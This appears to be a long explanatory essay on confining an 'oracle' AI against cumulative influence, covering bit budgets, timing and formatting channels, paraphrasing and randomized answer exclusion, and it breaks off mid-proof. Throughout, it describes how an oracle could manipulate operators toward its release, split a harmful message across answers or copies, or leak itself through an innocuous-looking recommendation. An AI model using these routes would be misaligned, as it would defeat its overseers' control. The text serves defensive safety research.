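# Defending against the cumulative influence of an AI oracle: budgets, randomized questions, several models, cross-checks and erasure

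## How many small answers add up to a large influence

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that is only allowed to answer questions. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The word describes how people confine a system more than how they build it. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, note that essentially any general AI becomes an oracle once its operator restricts it to answering questions.

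The idea of an AI oracle appeals to researchers partly because it requires little agreement about values. Stuart Armstrong, in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, points out that libertarians, communists and religious groups would want a freely acting AI to have different values, but could all accept the same description of a safe oracle, which is that it stays in its box and answers accurately. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, add that such a system could help researchers work out how to build safe autonomous agents later.

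An oracle's answers change what people do. An oracle with aims of its own could flatter its operators, bargain with them, or give them a useful design with a hidden flaw. It could also become so useful that nobody dares to switch it off. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. This early literature cites only thin evidence on persuasion. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in informal text games with human volunteers, who stood to win $10 if they kept him in. He persuaded them to let him out in three of five games. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes a more controlled trial, in which a chess player takes advice from an oracle that may secretly want the player to lose. The oracle is hostile often enough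 that ignoring all its advice works better than following all of it, and the player has to find a strategy better than either. The paper rates the whole oracle approach as only moderately promising.

Most real use of an adviser, like a chess game, involves a series of small decisions. Cumulative influence is the effect that a series of answers has on its readers' decisions, beyond what any single answer could have. An operator can inspect one answer, but it is much harder to work out the combined effect of two thousand.

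### The short answer list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from a deliberately pessimistic model in which an oracle chooses one output from a set. Most outputs end the exchange, but at least one, labelled *e*, eventually leads people to release the system. Release gives the highest possible reward and every other outcome gives less, so a system that maximises reward chooses *e*, however generously the operator scores honest answers. Nobody knows how easily a machine could manipulate people this way. The paper assumes the worst because a design that withstands an arbitrarily clever oracle should also withstand a weaker one.

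Of their two remedies, the counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, and the low-bandwidth oracle must pick each answer from a short list, *L*, that is fixed in advance and excludes *e*. In the extreme case, the operator asks the low-bandwidth oracle one question and permits only "yes" or "no". For more general answers, the operator estimates *K*, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and admits only messages shorter than *K*. The safety of this approach depends heavily on that estimate, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle the value of *K*.

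The design can still be useful within those limits. Suppose *L* lists 32 companies and the question is whose shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward (|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1), where |*L*| is the number of answers on the list and *r* is the place in which the chosen share finishes. The oracle gets 1 for choosing the best performer, 30/31 for the runner-up and 0 for the worst. The operator sees the name and can trade on it, so the announcement itself may push the price up. The short list does not prevent this, but it limits the oracle to 32 possible ways of influencing prices.

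### Why safe answers can make an unsafe pair

Suppose the operator has correctly judged that any message of up to 5 bits is harmless. Five bits can distinguish 32 answers, since a choice from a list of n answers carries at most log2(n) bits. A question with 1,024 possible answers therefore needs 10 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider working around the limit by asking one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and a second oracle for the other 5.

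Each oracle stays within its limit, but the operator joins the two halves into a 10-bit message drawn from *L* × *L*, the set of all pairs of permitted answers. Vetting *L* meant checking 32 answers, whereas *L* × *L* contains 1,024 pairs, and a third answer from the same list makes 32,768 possible sequences. Even if every answer in *L* is safe, a combination of them may not be, just as harmless letters can spell a harmful message.

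The workaround is safe if a test can show that the first 5 bits are right before the operator asks for the rest. The operator can then run the first oracle, reward it, and terminate it before starting the second. Often no such test exists. Suppose the 1,024 answers are candidate drugs, the first 5 bits narrow them to a block of 32, and the laboratory can try only one. Then neither oracle can receive its score until both have answered. Both rewards are still undecided when the operator reads the combined message, and if that message leads to the oracles' release, both get more reward than they would have by answering honestly. Each therefore has a reason to supply half of the message if it expects the other to supply the rest.

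This counterexample shows that a guarantee about single answers does not extend to pairs. It gives no reason to think that any particular 10-bit message would get an AI system released. Ten bits is roughly two letters of text, and Armstrong and O'Rourke give no example of a dangerous message that short. The practical worry is a longer series of answers, where the same reasoning applies and the combined message is no longer tiny.

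### Three routes

Cumulative influence can come about in three ways, and a defence that closes one of them may leave the others open.

The most familiar case is a single system in which rewards from later episodes affect current answers. An episode is one question, its answer and its scoring. Such an oracle might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release. It could also influence later episodes without aiming to escape. In the comments under Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, one reader observes that an oracle aiming to perform well overall has a reason to answer question 1 in a way that makes question 2 easier.

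Resetting the oracle after each answer, which Sarma and Hay list among the standard proposals, clears its memory but doesn't change its aims. A fresh copy with the same aims may be able to work out what earlier copies would have said. Häggström's *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* (2018) examines an especially strict version, proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which the oracle gives only yes/no answers and is reset after every one. The paper concludes that smuggling out a dangerous message may be possible in principle. Whether it could work in practice remains unclear, and depends on whether the oracle can hide the fact that some of its answers are dishonest.

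Several systems can also each contribute part of the influence, as in the 5-bit example. None of them needs an incentive beyond its own pending reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat this case as closely related to that of a single oracle whose reward spans many questions, but it needs a different fix. Restricting each system's reward to its own episode does not help when the episodes overlap. The operator has to make one oracle's score final before the next oracle starts.

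The remaining route requires no plan. An oracle may lean one way because of its training data or some quirk of how it learned, and the lean adds up. Suppose a foundation asks an oracle to choose between pairs of equally good projects, one from field A and one from field B, and the oracle names A 55% of the time. No single recommendation is wrong, but over 200 questions field A can expect about 110 grants, compared with about 100 from an even-handed adviser. Chance alone moves that count by about 7 in either direction, so nobody could tell the lean from luck. Over 2,000 questions, the excess is about 100 grants and the chance variation is about 22. The lean is clear by then, but the foundation has already awarded the grants.

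Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, simulated something similar with a news recommender that picked a top article for each simulated reader. Showing a topic always raised the reader's interest in it, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of reader. Even the basic version of the program, which learned only to predict the current click, caused drift. The researchers built the drift into the simulated readers, so the result is not evidence about real ones, but it illustrates that a system can reshape its audience without aiming to. The researchers also note that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not necessarily prevent it, because it may still occur incidentally.

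### What episodic reward assumes

Armstrong and O'Rourke call it crucial that a low-bandwidth oracle's reward be episodic, meaning that the system should pursue only the reward for its next output, not some state of the world many questions later. This is meant to keep the oracle from planning across questions. If it gains nothing from question 50, it has no incentive to give up reward on question 1 to prepare for it.

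Armstrong's *Contest* gives the condition in four parts: the oracle runs for a single episode, it gets its reward by the end of that episode, nobody asks it anything further in the meantime, and it is motivated only to do well on that episode. An operator can arrange the first three through scheduling and discipline, but the fourth depends on what training has produced, and no setting guarantees it. In the comments to the post, one participant objects to the habit of inferring what a system will be like from what would earn a high reward. In this participant's view, a useful argument would have to show that training will find a model with the desired property.

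Krueger and colleagues offer some experimental support for that caution. In one test, a learner plays a repeated game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next move. Constant cooperation averages 0 points a round and constant defection averages −½, so a learner that looks ahead should cooperate. The experimenters set the weight on all future reward to zero, and a learner with that setting should defect every time.

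Plain learners of one common type almost never cooperated. The experimenters then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, learners often ended up cooperating. The rule inside each learner still gave no weight to the future, but the selection among learners favoured those now benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

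Q-learning, a standard method, went wrong even without an outer loop. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, as though it were investing in its future, although nothing in it represented a future. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each move. Because the learner mostly repeated its last move, most of its data on cooperating came from rounds after it had cooperated, when cooperating earns 0, and most of its data on defecting came from rounds after it had defected, when defecting earns −½. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection.

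These results come from five runs of a two-move game, published in 2020, and cannot show how a large modern model would behave. They do show that setting the future weight to zero is a poor reason to conclude that a system ignores the future. Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy they call context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment so that no learner faces the results of its own earlier moves. In most settings it reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the level of the plain learners, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

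An operator can recreate the outer loop by accident. For example, a company might keep whichever version of its oracle pleased users most over three months. Even if each version was rewarded one question at a time, the company is selecting for results over three months, so it may end up with a version whose answers today make users happier months later.

### Four questions to put to any defence

Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* divides methods for controlling an oracle into those that restrict what it can do, those that shape its goals, and those that detect misbehavior. The first of four questions to ask about any proposed protection against cumulative influence is which of these types it belongs to.

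1. Does it remove the motive, limit the capacity or detect the attempt? Episodic reward goes after the motive, and so does nothing about a lean that has no motive behind it. A short answer list limits capacity, which restrains a schemer and a merely biased system alike.

2. What must be true of the oracle? A ceiling on the number and length of answers holds whatever the system wants. The claim that a long run of short answers is safe needs more, namely that the oracle really does treat each episode as the only one.

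3. What does it cost in useful answers? With a low-bandwidth oracle the operator gives up open questions and any long discussion to clarify terms. Armstrong's *Contest* works through the case of a funder choosing among a million research projects. The funder cannot just ask which is best and then fund it, because there would be nothing to score the answer against. Instead the oracle names team A, the funder draws team B at random, and the oracle earns its reward if A has done better by the end of a year. One answer has cost a year's wait and a second grant.

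4. Does it weaken as the number of questions grows? An oracle that can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" needs longer to mount a manipulation, but every further question gives it another opening. If a safeguard fails independently on one question in a thousand, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over 100 questions and 63% over 1,000.

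## Setting a total budget for queries and answers

The most direct way to limit the combined effect of many answers is to set a bit budget, a ceiling on the total information, in bits, that the oracle can choose across all questions. Like a short answer list, a bit budget limits the oracle's capacity for influence but does not change its motives. An operator can enforce it with little more than a counter that shuts the system down when the budget runs out. Counting everything the oracle can vary is harder, as is showing that the ceiling is low enough to make a difference.

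### Counting what the oracle can choose

Each answer carries at most log2|*L*| bits, so the answers to *N* questions carry at most *N* × log2|*L*| bits. Twenty questions with eight options each come to 20 × 3 = 60 bits, which means the oracle picks one of 8^20, or about 10^18, possible series of answers. If the lists differ in length, the operator adds up the bits question by question. If the next question depends on the last answer, some runs may use more bits than others, and the budget has to cover the run that uses the most.

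The count should cover the whole transcript, meaning everything the operator observes from the oracle over the series, including refusals and delays. An oracle that may decline to answer has nine possible outcomes per question instead of eight, or 3.17 bits instead of 3. Over twenty questions, this raises the total from 60 bits to 63.4, which multiplies the number of possible transcripts by more than ten.

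People who protect statistical databases ran into the same problem. If a hospital's database refuses any query whose answer would expose a patient, the asker can infer from a refusal that there was something to expose. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a way of vetting queries that avoids this leak. An oracle's refusals also steer the user, who tends to respond by rephrasing the question, relaxing a restriction or asking about something else.

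Delays are worse because the time of an output can in principle encode an unbounded amount of information, as Zhang, Askarov and Myers note in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*. Even if the operator can tell only in which second of a minute an outcome arrived, the nine possible outcomes per question become 540, and twenty questions carry 181.5 bits instead of 63.4. Shmatikov, in the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defines a timing channel as one that transmits information by when something happens rather than by what happens. Lampson (1973) posed the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, where he asked how to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to outsiders.

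If every answer arrives at a fixed time, its timing carries no information. For example, the operator's software could hold every answer until nine the next morning and record anything unfinished by then as a refusal, so a late answer adds no new outcome. The drawback is that easy questions take as long as hard ones. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a wrapper that instead delays outputs just enough to keep the information in their timing below a chosen bound. A tighter bound makes the system slower.

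Formatting also needs to be restricted. If the oracle can write "B", "b" or "B.", it has three ways to give the same answer, and each question can carry another 1.6 bits. A program can prevent this by reading the oracle's choice and printing the operator's own wording for it. Numbers need to be rounded. A probability in whole percentage points has 101 possible values and carries 6.7 bits, while one rounded to the nearest ten points carries 3.5. Free text carries far too much information for a budget this small. A 280-character explanation in lower-case letters and spaces can carry about 1,330 bits, as much as 420 questions with eight options and a refusal.

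An answer chosen from a list of eight should count as three bits, even if the oracle nearly always picks one of the same two, because an oracle can behave predictably on most days and use its full freedom when it matters. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point for data analysis, where the worry is that an output depends too closely on the data behind it. Take a bad event that would have a one-in-a-billion chance if the output were independent of the data. An output that carries one bit *on average* can raise that chance to as much as 1.7%, but with a hard limit of one bit, the chance can only double, to two in a billion. Counting possible outputs gives a hard limit of this kind. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) uses a worst-case measure of leakage that never exceeds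 the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, whatever process produces them.

### What a budget guarantees

A count of bits is not yet a statement about safety. To get one, compare the oracle with a set of dice. Let *p* be the probability that some particular harm would follow if every outcome, refusals included, came from a uniformly random draw that ignored the question. Let *q* be the probability of the same harm with the real oracle, and let *k* be the bit budget. Then *q* is at most 2^*k* × *p*. The derivation for oracles is this text's own, though it uses only elementary probability:

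1. Fix the operator's procedure, including how each question depends on earlier answers. With a budget of *k* bits, random draws reproduce any given transcript with probability at least 1/2^*k*.

2. Whatever transcript the oracle would produce, the dice therefore have at least a 1/2^*k* chance of producing the same one by luck. When they do, the same things happen afterwards.

3. So if the oracle causes the harm with probability *q*, the dice cause it with probability at least *q*/2^*k*. That means *p* ≥ *q*/2^*k*, and rearranging gives *q* ≤ 2^*k* × *p*.

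The argument holds however intelligent the oracle is and however much it knows about its readers. It also holds when questions depend on earlier answers, because dice that have matched the oracle's answers so far will receive the same next question. It assumes that the oracle affects the world only through the transcript, so *k* is wrong if there is an uncounted channel.

Dwork and colleagues prove a closely related result for data analysis. If the earlier outputs of an analysis fit into *k* bits, the analyst's next step has at most 2^*k* possible versions. If each version would go wrong with probability at most β on fresh data, the chosen version goes wrong with probability at most 2^*k* × β, even though the analyst chose it after seeing the earlier outputs.

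If *p* is one in a billion (10^-9), a 20-bit budget gives a bound of about 1,050,000 × 10^-9, or roughly 0.1%. A 30-bit budget gives a bound slightly above 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

| Budget | Highest possible chance of the harm, if *p* = 10^-9 | Questions with 8 options and a refusal | Yes/no questions with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in a million | 3 | 6 |
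| 20 bits | 0.1% | 6 | 12 |
| 25 bits | 3.4% | 7 | 15 |
| 30 bits | no guarantee | 9 | 18 |

These are small numbers of questions. The 63.4-bit series of twenty questions would need a *p* below about 1 in 10^22 to meet the 0.1% standard. The table also makes longer runs look slightly safer than they are, because it holds *p* fixed when even answers chosen by dice have more chances to do harm in a longer run.

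Nobody can measure a *p* this small. To be 95% confident that it lies below one in a billion, an operator would have to run the whole procedure with random answers about three billion times without incident. The operator has to justify the value by argument instead. With 20 bits there are about a million possible transcripts, and if even one of them would do the harm, random answers would produce it about once in a million runs. Putting *p* at one in a billion therefore means being 99.9% sure that no transcript the oracle could produce would do the harm. The operator still has to make that judgement, but the budget keeps the set of transcripts small enough that it might be reasonable.

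### When the harm is already common

For many ordinary harms *p* is large. The essayist Gwern gave an example in an online discussion of what an oracle could do with a single bit. A user asks for a plan to cure cancer and gets one that involves renting cloud computers, running biology software and storing the results in a database. Nothing in the plan looks suspicious. MongoDB and PostgreSQL are both respectable choices for the database, and the plan names MongoDB. In Gwern's telling, MongoDB has a history of insecure default settings, and the user doesn't think to set a password. Within hours, strangers find the open database, copy the oracle and strip out its safety training. An oracle could bring about this outcome just by choosing MongoDB over PostgreSQL.

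Suppose that choosing MongoDB always leads to the leak and choosing PostgreSQL never does. Even a perfectly neutral oracle, choosing by coin flip, would then leak itself half the time, so *p* = ½. With *k* = 1, the bound is 2 × ½ = 1. This bound is correct, but it gives the operator no protection because a probability can never exceed 1.

One reply in the discussion was that this is an ordinary security failure that can be fixed by keeping the oracle's machine off the internet and carrying out the plan on a different one. That seems right, and it suggests that before counting bits, an operator can imagine replacing the oracle with dice and ask what would go wrong. Any harm that turns up quickly needs a direct fix, such as removing the insecure database from the list or having an engineer check the settings. Gwern would expect many such harms, because insecure systems vastly outnumber secure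 ones and security takes deliberate effort. If so, a bit budget comes late, after somebody has made the random answers safe.

The slow lean described earlier is another harm that would often occur even if the answers were random. A foundation that made 200 choices between fields A and B by coin flip would give A at least 110 grants about 9% of the time. The bound on the probability of that outcome already exceeds 100% at 4 bits, and the series uses 200 bits. A budget can therefore guard against a rare, specific combination of answers, but it does little to prevent a modest tilt across many answers.

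The number of bits also doesn't measure how bad the harm would be. John Wentworth, in *How Many Bits of Optimization Can One Bit of Observation Unlock?*, conjectured that a system which observes some number of extra bits gains at most that many bits of control over the outcome. He then found a counterexample, in which a channel can carry a million bits but opens only to a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess gets through about once in 10^15 attempts, and on average transmits around a billionth of a bit. A sender who knows the password transmits a million. This is consistent with the 2^*k* bound, since random guessing would also find the password once in 2^50 tries. But an oracle with a 50-bit budget could tell its readers the password. The budget limits how precisely the oracle can select an outcome, while the size of the damage depends on which outcomes are possible.

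### What privacy budgets can teach

The best-developed theory of query budgets comes from data privacy. When analysts query a company's records about people, answers that reveal nothing separately can reveal a lot together. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who can see how many employees are receiving prenatal care. If the number rises on the day someone joins the company, the employer has learned something about that person. Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to each answer. An analysis is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more protection.

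Under basic composition, the losses add up, so *m* analyses with the same ε have a total of *m*ε. Steinke compares the total to a sum of money that a designer divides among the parts of a system. Giving one query a larger share makes its answer more accurate but leaves less for the rest, so someone has to decide which queries matter most. An oracle's operator faces the same decision. A budget of twenty bits is enough for a dozen yes/no questions that the oracle may refuse to answer, or for one question with about a million possible answers.

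Advanced composition gives a lower total for long series, in exchange for a small probability δ′ that the guarantee fails:

ε′ = √(2*m* ln(1/δ′)) × ε + *m*ε(e^ε − 1)

With 100 analyses at ε = 0.1 and δ′ of one in a million, the basic total is 10 and the advanced total is about 6.3. With only 10 analyses, the basic total is 1 and the advanced total is 1.8, so the advanced formula gives a lower total only when there are many queries. The advanced theorem, as stated in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), holds even if an adversary picks each new query after seeing the earlier outputs. Exact calculation can give an even lower total. In a numerical comparison with ε = 0.005, *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) found that advanced composition overstated the best possible total by 30 to 40%.

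Oracle budgets generally don't allow a similar saving, because the saving comes from random noise. In Steinke's example, the worst case for privacy occurs only if the noise in all *m* answers is positive, which has a probability of 1/2^*m*. Over many answers the noise mostly cancels out, and the advanced formula relies on this. An oracle that picks its own answers can choose the worst transcript on purpose, so the bits add up in full, as in basic composition.

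In data privacy, a trusted program adds noise to protect the data from the asker, who may be an attacker. With an oracle, the asker is the one who needs protection, but the operator can still add noise between the oracle and the asker. Suppose there are 20 yes/no questions with no refusals, and a program flips each answer with probability ¼ before anyone reads it. The oracle can then make a chosen answer appear with probability at most ¾, compared with ½ for a coin flip. Each question multiplies the bound by 1.5 instead of 2, so the series uses 11.7 bits of the budget instead of 20. However, about five of the twenty answers will be wrong, and asking again to find out which ones uses more of the budget.

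Processing an answer further uses no more of the budget in either setting. This is a theorem in differential privacy. For an oracle, it means staff can discuss, summarise and argue about an answer as much as they like, as long as they don't ask the oracle to write the summary.

Dwork and colleagues study a problem closer to the oracle case, because they count short answers directly against a budget. An analyst builds a predictive model on one set of data and checks it on a second set, called the holdout. After enough checks, the analyst's choices start to fit accidents of the holdout, and the checks become worthless. In one remedy, the analyst can query the holdout only through a program. If results on the two data sets agree, the program returns one bit to confirm this. Otherwise, it returns a figure with noise added. The number of checks can then grow exponentially with the size of the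 holdout, provided that the number of failed checks grows no faster than the square of that size. A second remedy relies on the fact that a transcript has a very short description if most of its answers are "fine". *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) shows that results also stay valid if each query uses only a random subsample of the data and returns few bits. However, the operator of an oracle has no obvious way to give the oracle a random sample of what it knows.

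The idea of a short description does carry over. Suppose the operator writes down a yes or no answer to each of 100 questions before asking the oracle. The oracle can agree, disagree or refuse, and the exercise ends at the third departure, meaning a disagreement or refusal. There is 1 possible transcript with no departures, and there are 200 with one, 19,800 with two and 1,293,600 with three. The total is about 1.3 million, or 20.3 bits. Without the three-departure limit, the same 100 questions would allow 158.5 bits. The 2^*k* bound still applies, provided that *p* now refers to a random draw from those 1.3 million transcripts. The oracle can only review the operator's answers and depart from at most three of them, which may be enough if the operator is usually right.

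Data analysts can collect fresh data and start again with a full budget. This is harder with an oracle, where the nearest equivalent would be a new group of readers who have not seen the earlier answers and whose decisions do not combine with those of the first group.

### Who shares a budget, and when it starts again

This suggests that a budget should cover all the answers that could contribute to the same harm. Budgets for each topic are fine for harms that stay within a topic. If an oracle gets 20 bits on medicine and 20 on finance, and *p* is one in a billion in each case, the total chance of a harm confined to one field or the other is at most about 0.2%. A harm that draws on both sets of answers can use all 40 bits, which is too many for the bound to guarantee anything. If the same people read both, a sensible operator would track the bits used on each topic and the total.

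Bits also add up across people. If fifty employees each ask one yes/no question that the oracle may refuse to answer, they use 1.6 bits each and 79 bits in total. The 1.6-bit figure applies to a harm that works through one person, such as talking an engineer into something. The 79-bit figure applies to anything the organisation does on the basis of all fifty answers. Both figures count only read answers, meaning those that a person, or a system people rely on, sees and may act on. Someone who asks five times and reads all five replies has used five answers' worth of the budget. Reading only a majority vote among several models would use less, for reasons explained under that defence. A limit of 20 or 30 bits suits a small number of consequential questions, but not a public chat service, which would exhaust it within the first few exchanges.

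Replacing the model does not normally reset the count. Suppose a company installs a new oracle every month and gives each one 20 bits. If the answers from different months cannot combine, twelve limits of 0.1% add up to about 1.3% for the year. If they can, the year's answers count as 240 bits. Answers can combine even if the models never communicate, because users often paste old answers into new questions, and models trained on similar data may be biased in the same direction without coordinating.

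Independent checking, which Armstrong and O'Rourke require before a second oracle starts, is a better reason to count fewer bits against the budget. The reduction depends on how many of the possible answers could pass the check. If only one of 32 can pass, and nobody sees the ones that fail, the oracle can choose only between passing and failing, so its answer uses 1 bit of the budget instead of 5. If the check cannot tell good answers from bad until later, the operator counts the full number of bits until then.

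The ceiling itself is probably the hardest rule to keep. By the time the budget runs out, users have seen how helpful the oracle is, and they will have a good case for a few more questions. The technical objection to an extension is that if the operator reads the answers before deciding whether to grant more bits, the oracle has influenced the decision. A budget of 20 bits with a possible 10 more on review is therefore a budget of 30 bits, and at *p* = 10^-9 the guarantee is lost before the first question.

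An operator can at least fix the maximum in advance, including any extensions, and reserve some bits for follow-up questions. If circumstances really change, people who have not read the transcript and do not depend on the oracle for their work could decide whether to raise the maximum, though even they will hear from colleagues how good the answers were.

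## Rewording questions and randomizing what may be answered

A bit budget does not stop an oracle from coordinating its choices, for instance by using one answer to prepare for the next. An operator can make coordination harder by randomly varying the wording, layout and order of the questions. A more drastic option is to randomly rule out most of the possible answers, which also reduces the number of bits the oracle controls.

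### Changing the questions

The simplest step is to have a separate program paraphrase each question before the oracle sees it. This disrupts any response that depends on exact wording. For example, a user might paste an old answer into a new question, and its phrasing could carry a signal from one copy of the oracle to the next. A paraphrase would probably destroy the signal, as long as the program that writes it is not a copy of the oracle. But a paraphrase has to preserve the question's meaning, which may reveal the question's place in a series. No matter how the program rewords "Which of the two remaining sites should we build on?", the oracle can tell that someone has already narrowed the choice.

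Shuffling and relabeling the options disrupts codes that depend on position. If the letters an oracle picks spell out a message, a program can hide the message from the reader by shuffling each list before the oracle sees it and showing the reader only the text of the chosen option. The oracle can still use a code based on content. For example, it could rank eight options alphabetically and pick the fifth, and a reader who knew the rule would recover 3 bits.

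Shuffling the options cancels out a bias towards whichever comes first. Suppose the foundation's oracle has no preference between fields A and B but names the first project listed 55% of the time. If A's project always comes first, A would get about 110 of the 200 grants. If a coin flip decides the order, A would get about 100. Shuffling doesn't cancel out a bias towards field A itself. If the oracle names A's project 55% of the time regardless of order, A would still get about 110.

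The operator can also randomize which questions to ask, and in what order. Suppose the operator writes 200 questions in advance and draws 20. If an oracle's plan uses one particular question to set up another, the chance that both are drawn is about 1%, and the chance that they are also in the right order is about 0.5%. For a plan that needs three particular questions, the chance that all three are drawn is below 0.1%. Randomizing doesn't help against a plan that works with almost any of the questions. The operator also gives up follow-up questions and leaves 180 prepared questions unanswered.

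None of these steps lowers the bit count, so the 2^*k* × *p* bound stays the same. They also don't stop an oracle from consistently preferring certain content, because an oracle that favours field A can recognise it in any wording, position or order.

### How often answers change

Language models often change their answers when someone rewords a question, so an operator who paraphrases questions needs to know how much change is normal. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. They generated paraphrases with GPT-4.1-mini and discarded any that stayed too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks on meaning. They also turned off random sampling, so that any change in an answer would come from the wording.

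Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by 5 points or less, but individual answers were much less stable. In the worst cases, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across paraphrases on 23% of questions, and 47% of question sets received conflicting grades. GPT-4.1 did better than most, but its grades still conflicted on 15% of question sets in a school mathematics test and 30% in a test of short factual questions.

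Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found that answers to multiple-choice tests changed by a similar amount. They put about 53,000 questions to 34 models, each in its original wording and five paraphrases, with the options in the same order. On average, models chose at least two different options for 15 to 30% of the questions. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate.

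In older work cited by Faghih and colleagues, Sclar and colleagues found even larger effects, with trivial formatting changes that could move accuracy by up to 76 points. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models with 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. Under one common scoring method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. Even so, when people graded a sample of answers, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions.

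The order of the options can also change a model's answer. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) took 1,140 questions from a broad test of academic knowledge and rotated the options through every starting position. GPT-4.1 mini changed its choice at least once on 20% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23% and Llama-3.1-8B on 55%. On an easier science test, the rates for the four models in the study ranged from 6 to 30%.

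Larger models seem less sensitive to the position of the correct answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to each position in turn and compared accuracy at the best and worst positions. When the models answered directly, without examples, the gap was 15 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and under 4 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually narrowed the gap, although GPT-5.2 still had a 21-point gap in Chinese. Position had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 in its "thinking" mode, which produces a long chain of reasoning before the answer.

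### Why a changed answer is weak evidence of manipulation

Many of these changes have ordinary causes, including chance, because models usually generate text partly at random. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past American law school admission tests. Shuffling the options changed whether the answer was right on 0.5% of the questions for GPT-5 and on 25 to 30% for two small models, with changes from right to wrong about as common as the reverse. Ku also asked every question five times unchanged. GPT-5 gave five identical answers 93% of the time, and the small models only 35 to 45% of the time. Chance therefore seems enough to explain the effect of shuffling here, but in *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, reordering the options affected Grok 4's results on one small dataset more than random sampling did.

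Uncertainty is another ordinary cause. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that, across 41 versions of small models and 12 benchmarks, the rate of changed answers tracks the models' accuracy and the uncertainty of their output. If a model gives two options nearly equal probability, a trivial edit can change which one it chooses. This can happen even when the model favours no position. When Hanna and Feng asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, its accuracy became almost equal across positions, yet it still changed its choice on 53% of the questions.

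Suppose an honest oracle changes its answer on 20% of paraphrased questions and a manipulative one on 25%. An operator who initially thought manipulation was 1% likely should raise that estimate to only about 1.25% after seeing one change. There is also little reason to expect a manipulative oracle to change its answers more often than an honest one. An oracle with a fixed aim may change them less, like the one in Gwern's example, which could recommend the insecure database in every version of the plan.

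The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose the foundation's oracle changes its recommendation on 40 of the 200 questions when they are paraphrased, and 30 of those changes favour field A. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. The operator would have good reason to suspect a bias that depends on wording, but would not have evidence of a plan.

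Gathering such evidence uses up the bit budget, since somebody has to read the extra answers. For everyday questions, asking once with a randomly chosen paraphrase and option order uses less of the budget.

### Ruling out most answers at random

*How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) proposes a stronger kind of randomization for questions with vastly many acceptable answers, such as requests for a design or a computer program. The method assumes a powerful but untrustworthy oracle and a program that can check whether an answer is acceptable. An acceptable answer is dangerous if it also serves some other goal of the oracle's. Fischer argues that answers highly optimized for another goal must be rare. If so, the operator can rule out answers at random until there are probably no dangerous answers left but still some acceptable ones.

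The operator does this with a hash function, a rule that assigns every possible answer a number from 0 to *m* − 1. The operator draws the rule at random from a family of rules, tells the oracle which rule was drawn, and accepts only answers whose number is 0. The family must be "strongly universal", meaning that each answer is equally likely to get any number and that one answer's number gives no information about any other's. A short random key is enough to specify the rule, whereas a random list of permitted answers would be enormous.

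The proof in *How to safely use an optimizer* is short:

1. Each answer gets the number 0 with probability 1/*m*. The chance that at least one dangerous answer survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is |*D*|/*m*.

2. On average, |*S*|/*m* acceptable answers survive. Because any two answers get their numbers independently, the variance of this count is (|*S*|/*m*)(1 − 1/*m*).

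3. If no acceptable answer survives, the count has fallen short of its average by the whole of that average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of this is at most the variance divided by the square of the average. That works out at (*m* − 1)/|*S*|, which is below *m*/|*S*|.

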